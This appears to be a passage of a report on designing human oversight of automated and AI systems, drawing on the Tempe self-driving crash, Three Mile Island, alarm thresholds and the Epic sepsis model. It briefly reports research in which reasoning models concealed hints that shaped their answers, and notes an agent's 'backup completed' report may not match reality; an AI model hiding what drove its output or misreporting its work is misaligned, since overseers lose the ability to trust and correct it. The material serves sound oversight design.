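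The point about the valve is the strongest for designers of AI oversight, because an overseer is there largely for the cases in which the AI is wrong. The simulator study provides little evidence about those cases, though it does show that more automation need not make experts less aware of their plant. In an exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that anyone can deduce performance in a complex system from experimental data. Even a designer who finds the meta-analysis persuasive should therefore test the proposed division of work with the people who will do it.

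The trade-off also depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose more automation gains G in each normal case, costs an extra L in each failure and fails with probability p. It is worth having on average when:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the insulin system saves a nurse one minute per adjustment and fails once in 1,000 adjustments, the time saved outweighs the failures only if each failure does less harm than losing 999 minutes, or about 17 hours, of nursing time. A brain injury is far worse than that, so to be justified, more automation would also have to prevent injuries in normal use. It might do so if it controls blood sugar better than nurses can.

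### When people and machine depend on each other

All these schemes divide work between people and machines, but the two often need each other for the same task. The insulin system can calculate a dose faster than the nurse, but the nurse may know that someone has just disconnected the patient's feeding tube. Assigning the calculation to the system does not give it that information, and without the information its dose will be wrong, however well it calculates.

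Interdependence analysis is a method for finding such links. It comes from Coactive Design, an approach that Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed for human-robot teams and published in 2014. As Kovesdi and colleagues describe it, the designer first breaks the work into small tasks without deciding who does them, and lists the information, knowledge and abilities that each task requires. The designer then compares different arrangements, asking in each case who could perform the task and who could support them. Finally, the designer works out what the interface must provide under three headings:

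- Observability: each side can see the relevant state of the other. The nurse sees which glucose reading the system used and how old it is.
- Predictability: each side can anticipate what the other will do. The nurse sees the next planned dose before the pump changes.
- Directability: each side can influence the other. The nurse can enter "feeding stopped", and the system recalculates.

Designers using a Fitts list can easily miss the last of these, because the nurse neither calculates the dose nor sets the pump. But without that button, the nurse could only accept the dose or switch the system off.

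Kovesdi and colleagues include this method in a wider set that Emilie Roth and colleagues proposed in 2019. The set covers the demands of the work, other ways of distributing it, the dependencies between people and automation, and the trade-offs between options. Kovesdi and colleagues also suggest System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers map every control action and its feedback, then identify when each action would be unsafe. For instance, raising the insulin dose is safe while the patient is being fed but unsafe after feeding stops.

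These methods help analysts ask better questions and write more specific requirements, but analysts can still misjudge what a tired nurse will notice. Kovesdi and colleagues regard simulator trials with operators as the "gold standard" for comparing allocations. They found few published examples of function allocation on real nuclear projects, so there is little evidence about which method works best in practice.

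### What four decades of methods have produced

In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), NRC researchers reviewed the function allocation methods that had appeared since the agency's 1983 guidance. They screened 8,729 works and kept 123. More than 39% of these used purely qualitative methods, such as expert discussion, and nearly 25% used quantitative ones, such as simulation. Most of the rest mixed the two. Quantitative methods had not become significantly more common over time.

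Few of the works cited the Fitts list, but its influence persisted. Nearly all those that discussed how to keep people involved recommended that machines do routine work and people keep authority over decisions, especially where the risk was high. The reason the researchers gave was that current machines cannot exercise judgement and expertise well enough. That reason weakens as AI improves, so a designer who relies on it will have to reconsider the division of work with each new model.

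It also conflicts with nuclear guidance from 1992, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency assigned functions to automation if errors would have severe consequences. The two positions make sense for different machines. Engineers can test a simple automatic shutdown thoroughly, and it may well be more dependable than a person under stress. But they cannot test a neural network in every situation it might meet, so severe consequences are a reason to check its decisions independently.

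Most of the literature favoured moderate automation, which the reviewers place at levels 5 and 6 of the Sheridan and Verplank scale. These levels are less cautious than "moderate" suggests, because at both the machine has already chosen the action, which puts them past the point where Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest losses. Their meta-analysis also found no level that brought benefits without drawbacks, and they doubted any simple rule that medium automation is best.

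The works that discussed keeping people involved also favored dynamic allocation, in which tasks move between person and machine as conditions change. In one assembly task, a robot took over more of the work when its human partner slowed down or made mistakes, and gave it back when the partner recovered. Most of the literature favored letting the person control these changes, but differed on what should prompt them. Dynamic allocation can keep skills fresh and even out workload, but the overseer must always know who is doing what. An earlier NRC study found the agency's guidance insufficient for judging what should trigger a change and how the operators' roles should shift.

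The reviewers also found that existing methods have no clear place for functions that physical processes perform. When a tube bursts in a steam generator, for example, automation normally shuts down the reactor, operators isolate the damaged generator, and water can circulate naturally to cool the core. Nobody has to control that flow, but operators need to know whether it is working, because a valve that a maintenance crew left closed could stop it.

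The review counts researchers' recommendations but does not assess how well their experiments support them. It also leaves out research on driving, because the reviewers considered driving too different from running a nuclear plant.

### Task analysis and the time test

Once a designer has a provisional allocation, task analysis shows whether people can do their share. For an overseer, the time test from the grid example has four parts:

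time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time available

The time available ends before the harm begins, because a remedy takes time to work. Suppose the insulin pump wrongly doubles a dose. The patient's glucose is 7 millimoles per litre and falls by 0.1 a minute, so it reaches a dangerous level of 4 after 30 minutes. Stopping the pump and giving sugar takes 8 minutes to halt the fall. The nurse therefore has 22 minutes. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

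| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Detect: two low readings trigger an alarm, and the nurse reaches the bed | 13 minutes |
| Understand: the nurse checks the pump and tests a blood sample | 4 minutes |
| Decide: the nurse rules out other causes | 1 minute |
| Act: the nurse stops the pump and gives sugar | 2 minutes |
| Total | 20 minutes |

The design meets the 22-minute limit on average, but the total time varies from case to case. If it follows a bell curve with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 4, the nurse will be late in about 31% of cases. Sounding the alarm after one low reading instead of two might save 5 minutes, which would reduce late responses to about 4% of cases but cause more false alarms. Real response times often have a longer tail of slow cases than a bell curve, so the true share would probably be higher than 4%.

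The allocation also determines when the time limit starts. If the system only recommends doses, a wrong one does no harm until the nurse approves it. If the system controls the pump, the 22 minutes start without the nurse's approval. When people cannot pass the test, the designer can let the pump stop itself as glucose falls, or leave people out of the safety case for that hazard, an option a later section covers.

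### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the car by adding its own sensors and software to a Volvo. One employee, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what happened:

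| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down, though she would have had a clear view |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", then to "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | The software plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
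| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking remains suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Takes the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators routinely encountered them.

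In ordinary driving, the car performed all four stages itself, but Uber left the operator the rarest and most urgent task, handling the hardest emergencies. Its engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They had programmed the car to sound an alert and slow down gradually if, after that second, it could not avoid a collision within its braking limits. It would not brake hard just to soften the impact. The alert came too late to help the operator.

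Volvo's emergency braking system could have done that task. Uber had set it to switch off in autonomous mode because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The time test shows what Uber was asking of the operator. When the car first detected Herzberg, it was 350 feet (107 metres) away and moving at 19.8 metres a second. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g, which would stop it in about 22 metres. To stop short of her, the operator had to start braking within:

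(107 − 22) / 19.8 ≈ 4.3 seconds

If an attentive person needs 1.5 seconds to detect a dark figure at night, and half a second each to understand, decide and press the brake, the full response takes 3 seconds, which is within the time available. A two-second glance away at the wrong moment extends it to 5 seconds, which is too long. (The section on overriding gives measured takeover times.) In the last three minutes, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds.

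Even an operator who never looked away would have found it hard to decide when to intervene. Uber expected operators to do so only when a collision was imminent, so they had to give the car a chance to respond. If the car normally braked at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, it would begin about 65 metres from an obstacle. An operator who waited until then to see whether it slowed down would have had only 2.2 seconds to notice that it hadn't and to brake hard. This assumes the car had to stop completely, though slowing down might have given Herzberg time to clear the lane. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

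The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone. It had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, against company rules, and she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. But the NTSB also called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing causes. She had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. Uber seldom checked the cameras inside its cars, yet it had already caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. A design that depends on unbroken attention from people with almost nothing to do will fail with many of them, whatever the rules are.

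Uber had also removed the second person from each car. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, with a simpler tablet for recording, so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. The NTSB found that the tablet had made recording easier, but that removing the second person increased the demands on the driver and left nobody to notice when the driver stopped watching the road.

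Uber resumed testing nine months later with a different division of work. It put two people in each car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and limited the speed to 25 mph. It removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Engineers had solved the radar conflict by moving Uber's radars to a different frequency, and had decided which system's braking commands took priority.

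## What the overseer's screen must show

After dividing the work, the designer has to show the overseers what the machine is doing. A screen can contain every reading on the task analysis list and still mislead if it shows a command as though the machine had carried it out. An indicator light with this flaw contributed to the Three Mile Island accident, the most serious in the history of American commercial nuclear power.

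### The light at Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down, both as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open.

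A light on the control panel showed whether the valve's opening mechanism had electric power. When the power went off, the light went off too, and the crew concluded that the valve had closed. Engineers had installed the light after the valve stuck open during start-up tests, but it could not detect a valve that was stuck open.

The crew could not see how much water covered the reactor core either. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor vessel had no water-level instrument because it was always full in normal operation. Operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that regulates the pressure. That level rose even as the reactor lost water, at first partly because the water expanded as it heated, and later because steam pushed water from the vessel into the tank. The crew had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely,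 so they switched off one of the two emergency pumps that were refilling the system and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of what the cooling system could hold.

| What the crew noticed | How they understood it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The valve light went off | The valve had closed | The valve had lost power but was still open |
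| The pressurizer level rose | The reactor had plenty of water | The reactor was losing water |
| The drain pipe below the valve was hot | Heat remained from the valve's brief opening | Steam was still escaping |
| The reactor's coolant pumps shook | The pumps or pipes might break | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

Each reading had an innocent explanation. The drain pipe reached 285°F. One procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve, but a small leak often kept the pipe close to that temperature. More than 100 alarms also went off within minutes, a problem the next section covers. The crew closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., after 2 hours and 22 minutes. Part of the core melted, but the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

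IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, concludes that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy" for the position of a valve. The NRC went on to require every control room to show the position of relief and safety valves. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, evaluated one way to do this, using microphone-like sensors on the outside of the valve to pick up the noise of escaping steam. These sensors work regardless of what signal the control circuit has sent. The requirement to show valve position remains in the interface requirements of Part 53.

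In general, the screen should show the state of the world separately from the machine's account of it. For the insulin system in the previous section, "dose reduced" could mean that the software sent a command, that the pump accepted it or that less insulin is now flowing. The nurse needs to see the command, the measured flow and the latest blood test as separate items, each with its source and age. If the command and the flow don't match, the screen should show both instead of combining them into one green symbol. An AI agent's report of "backup completed" is equivalent to the light at Three Mile Island, so the overseer also needs confirmation from the storage system that the files exist and can be opened.

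### Displaying the limits of the process

Even if every reading had been accurate, the crew would still have had to work out what the readings meant in combination. Most control-room screens are mimic displays, which show a diagram of pipes, pumps and valves with a reading beside each. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced around 1990, also shows the constraints on the process, such as the conservation of mass and energy.

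At Three Mile Island, for example, the important constraint was that water boils at a lower temperature when its pressure falls. The crew had readings of pressure and temperature, but they needed the relationship between them:

margin to boiling = boiling point at the current pressure − actual temperature

The margin reached zero about five and a half minutes into the accident. An ecological display would show the margin shrinking, and it might also show the water balance. On the figures above, an average of 320 gallons a minute was leaving the system and the emergency pump was adding less than 100, so the system was losing more than 220 gallons a minute, regardless of the pressurizer level reading.

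Showing the water balance helps an overseer notice faults that nobody predicted. Designers can provide an indicator for each failure they think of, but a leak they didn't think of still upsets the balance.

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested the idea with six licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of their own type of nuclear plant. The study compared ecological displays with a computerised version of the plant's original panels and with an improved version that added small trend graphs. Each crew worked through six scenarios, three of which were covered by plant procedures. An expert scored the crews' performance before and after the first alarm, awarding points for actions that specialists had defined in advance.

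The ecological displays produced a clear advantage only in unfamiliar scenarios before the first alarm. In theory, they should also have helped crews resolve those scenarios after the alarm, but they did not. The result comes from six operators, because the new displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, and the researchers found it after statistically controlling for workload. The evidence is modest and the benefit narrow, but spotting an unexpected problem before any alarm is a large part of an overseer's job.

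Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, found that professional operators completed simulator trials faster and with fewer control actions when they used an ecological display instead of their existing one. Operators who used a second version of the ecological display, which added information from a task analysis, also diagnosed faults better and scored higher overall. These results give designers good reason to show what a particular task requires as well as the physical constraints.

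Ecological displays depend on good sensors. When researchers gave a simulated plant fewer sensors, diagnosis suffered more with the ecological display than with the ordinary diagram, until the ecological display was no longer better. An accurate water balance requires accurate flow meters, and Three Mile Island had no meter on the stuck valve. The method also needs constraints to display. An electricity grid has them, since the power entering and leaving each substation must balance, but no physical law connects a job application with the right decision about it. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, a review 25 years after the method appeared, acknowledges usability concerns and misconceptions that arose as designers tried it in other fields.

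### Displaying what an agent intends

An overseer of an automated system also has to understand the automation. Morrow and Hughes Green point out that operators of new reactors will lose cues such as vibration and sound, and advise designers to make the intent of automated systems clear on the screen. Human factors researchers call this transparency. A widely used model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014, has three levels. A ship's automatic collision-avoidance system could display them like this:

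1. What the agent is doing and why it is doing it now: "Turning 20° to starboard to avoid the ferry."
2. Its reasoning: "The ferry has right of way and would pass within 300 metres."
3. The outcome it expects: "The ferry will pass 1,500 metres away in eight minutes."

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), 30 people directed several unmanned vehicles with the help of an agent. For each mission, the agent proposed two plans and recommended one, sometimes the worse one. As the display went from showing only the first level to showing all three, participants became better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. They also trusted the agent more, and their workload and response times did not rise.

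*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports similar results for 34 professional ship navigators. The navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. More transparency improved their situation awareness without raising their workload. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency also affected task performance.

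These results may not hold for every transparent display. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. "Transparency" can refer to a predicted path on a chart or to a page of text, so an average over such different displays is a poor guide to the effect of either. A designer has to test the particular display, and should test the overseer's decisions as well as their awareness, because a navigator may understand why the system is turning and still fail to see that the turn is wrong.

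The third level, unlike a list of reasons, gives the navigator a prediction to check. If the screen predicts that the ferry will pass 1,500 metres away in eight minutes, the navigator can follow the ferry on radar and see whether the prediction is coming true.

### Confidence scores and explanations

AI products more often display a confidence score or an explanation of the output. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 72 online participants to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the AI's confidence score followed its predictions more when the score was high, but their final answers were no more accurate. A low score can warn people that the AI may be wrong, but they need some knowledge of their own to find a better answer.

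The way a system expresses doubt can also affect how much people rely on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the AI less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Participants still followed some wrong answers. The benefit also depends on the AI expressing doubt in the right cases, which the Stanford scan-checking system described earlier did not always do.

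Explanations have a worse record. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited about 1,600 online workers to judge the sentiment of reviews or answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The workers did better with the AI's help, but no better when it also explained its answers than when it showed only its confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

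Clinicians did little better in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One, for example, diagnosed heart failure in every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more. The explanations were coloured overlays on the X-ray. For the biased models, the overlays highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have alerted the clinicians to the bias.

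| Help from AI | Change from the clinicians' 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians worked from written cases and could not examine patients. Even so, the study is the most relevant of these experiments to high-risk oversight because it tested professionals on errors that a real model could make.

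Explanations can still be useful if they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking much quicker than solving it. People apparently weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. By that logic, a box around a suspected bleed is a good explanation, because a radiologist can check that spot for blood. "No bleeding found" can't be explained this way, because the radiologist would have to read the whole scan to check it.

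### Making the person decide first

If people accept an AI's answer because it is already on the screen, the designer can withhold it until they have formed their own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with 199 online participants, who chose changes to meals to reduce carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to click to get it. Taken together, participants using these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who were shown the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants rated the most effective designs worst, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

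Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were no slower, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

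The value of the method therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose deciding first lowers agreement by the same amount for right and wrong outputs, and the AI is wrong in one case in twenty. With 19 right outputs for every wrong one, the method does more good than harm only if accepting a wrong output is more than 19 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Accepting an output that misses a bleed might be that harmful, but accepting a slightly awkward sentence in a report would not. The method is easier to justify if a disagreement sends the case to a second reader instead of leaving the first answer in place.

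### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

These experiments usually test whether people do better with AI than without it. An organisation deciding whether to have an overseer also needs to know whether a person and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected the evidence in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers. They compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and expressed the difference as Hedges' g:

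g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) / typical spread of the scores

A positive g means that the combination performed better. On average, the combinations performed worse, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but they outperformed people working alone, with a g of 0.64.

| Experiments | Average g against the better one alone |
|---|---|
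| The person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| Tasks that required a decision | −0.27 |
| Tasks that required creating something | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

The results in the first two rows probably differ because a person who is better at a task is also better at judging when the AI is wrong. Someone who is worse at it overrules right answers and accepts wrong ones. This is a problem for designers because more tasks move from the first row to the second as models improve. Displaying explanations or confidence made no significant difference to the result.

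Two later papers qualify this picture. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers were right. Human-AI combinations did relatively better when participants received that feedback after each case. Combinations that had both explanations and feedback tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone, while those with explanations but no feedback did markedly worse than the better one. Other differences between the experiments may explain this result, but it is plausible that people learn which explanations to distrust only by finding out which answers were wrong.

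*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases and a version of GPT adapted for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that was not significant. Both scores were clearly better than the 75% averaged with conventional resources, but there was no sign that clinicians working with the AI improved on the AI alone, which scored 90%.

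Average accuracy is an incomplete measure of oversight, because an overseer who corrects a few fatal errors but introduces a larger number of trivial ones would lower the average and still be worth having. The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly did not weight errors by harm, so they cannot settle whether a high-risk system needs an overseer. They do undermine the assumption that adding a person to an accurate AI necessarily makes it safer.

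### Evidence that does not come from the AI

An approver who sees only the AI's output, confidence and reasons is in the position Bainbridge called impossible. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction between overseers who judge independently and overseers who rely partly on what the system shows them. An overseer needs at least some independence from a system to assess it.

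Probability theory shows why. The approver wants to know whether the AI is right, and a piece of evidence changes the odds like this:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the AI is right / chance of the evidence if it is wrong)

Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases, which is odds of 19 to 1. It gives a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The explanation raises the odds only to about 20 to 1, and an approver who finds it convincing still accepts a wrong answer nearly 5% of the time. A separate blood test might agree with 95% of the right answers but only 10% of the wrong ones. If the test agrees, the odds rise to about 180 to 1, and the chance that the answer is wrong falls to about 0.6%. (These figures are illustrative.)

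Language models give fluent reasons for wrong answers, and those reasons may leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked for cases where a model changed its answer to match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but an approver can't tell from the reasons alone whether a newer model has left something out.

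The independent evidence can come from an instrument, an original document or conventional software. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites medication instructions in plain language for patients. Automatic checks compare the dose, timing and route in the new text with the structured medication record. If they contradict each other, the system sends the text to a human reviewer, along with the failed check and the passage that caused it. The design has not yet been tested with users, but it gives the reviewer something to compare the text with. A second AI model is a weaker source of evidence, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

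Evidence also loses its independence if the AI selects it. An approver who reads only the three documents that the AI cites will miss a fourth that contradicts them. The screen should therefore give access to the complete file. For irreversible actions, the designer should also put at least one item of outside evidence next to the approve button.

### A three-month trial of interface changes

Most of the experiments above lasted an hour or two, but overseers do the job for months. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course through a three-month lecture period. Besides teaching, the tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four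 questionnaires.

By the first workshop, after six weeks, the tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether it achieved anything. They had good reason, since the lecturer wanted to assess the quality of their comments before letting them affect the assistant. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What it let tutors do or see | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choose conversations by features such as length | Seven of the eight valued the control, though the work still felt repetitive |
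| Peer sharing | Post a conversation and a comment for the other tutors | A sense of community, and a wish to include students |
| Feedback inbox | Read comments on their own reviews | A welcome addition, but too infrequent |
| Save for later | Mark a conversation to return to | Little discussion, though one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Send a student a message, with no way for the student to reply | A more direct way to correct errors, but little sense of connection |
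| Change to the AI | See the assistant behave differently after researchers rewrote its instructions to reflect the tutors' comments | A clearer purpose, but continuing doubt about whether later comments mattered |

Between the workshops, self-rated mastery of the task rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. Ratings of how sociable the work was stayed the same or fell for seven tutors, despite their enthusiasm for peer sharing. The researchers suspect that sharing made the tutors notice how little contact the task offered.

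The tutors had the new interface for only about three weeks and received all six changes together, with no comparison group. The study measured how they experienced the work but did not test whether they found more bad answers. It is useful mainly for the problems it uncovered, including that tutors were not shown the result of each intervention. Berger and colleagues linked this kind of feedback to better performance. A screen can show that result only if the organisation acts on what overseers report and records what changed.

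Several tutors also enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues warn that encouraging this may make the work more rewarding but the overseers less independent, because they begin to judge the assistant by what it has taught them.

The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves. One noticed having treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. The tutors asked for a common standard, but nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, such as how much of a solution a hint should reveal. An interface can display such a standard and show where reviewers disagree about it, but someone responsible for the system has to write it first.

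## Alarms and requests for attention

Nobody can study every reading and output all day, so an overseer usually relies on the system to send an alert when something needs a decision. The alert may be an alarm, a flag on a suspicious output or an AI agent's request for permission. Designers have to make sure that alerts come when they are needed, in time and not too often.

### Setting the threshold

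A typical detector gives each output a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and flags those above a threshold. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to describe tired radar watchers, has names for the four possible results:

| | Harmful output | Harmless output |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | Hit | False alarm |
| Detector does not flag it | Miss | Correct rejection |

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more harmful outputs but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the designer needs a detector that better separates harmful outputs from harmless ones.

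The right threshold depends on what each error costs. If an output with a given score has a chance p of being harmful, flagging it is worthwhile when:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. But this calculation treats each flag separately, so it leaves out the cumulative harm of false alarms, which is that people learn to ignore alarms.

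### Why most flags are false

Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 95% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones. In 100,000 outputs:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

Only 95 of the detector's 5,090 flags, or 1.9%, are correct. The detector is fairly accurate, but there are 999 harmless outputs for every harmful one, so flagging even 5% of the harmless ones produces 4,995 false alarms. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only about 0.1% of harmless outputs.

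The person reading the flags is therefore still looking for something rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. If the reader also missed 30% of the harmful outputs that the detector flagged, the two together would catch about two-thirds of all harmful outputs.

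Readers may also stop checking most flags. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Someone who did this with the flags above would ignore 98 in 100. The comparison is rough because the participants were students and their alarms were true far more often than these flags. But the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) warns of the same habit among plant operators who receive too many alarms.

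### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had properly evaluated it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of a sepsis alert model, covering 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. It identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly in only 183 cases, which means it flagged 38 stays for each one in which the alert might have improved the treatment.

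Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported Epic's objection that the researchers had set a low threshold, which increases false alarms. The objection is correct, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but calls the company's definition, which is based on billing codes, imprecise.

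The first version also tended to alert clinicians late. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients in which the model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, by which point clinicians already suspected it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a median warning time of zero minutes in two emergency departments.

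In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version flagged patients a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

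The sepsis model's alert threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital installing the model cannot simply copy its neighbour's threshold. The model needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, so no reliable alert could have come in time.

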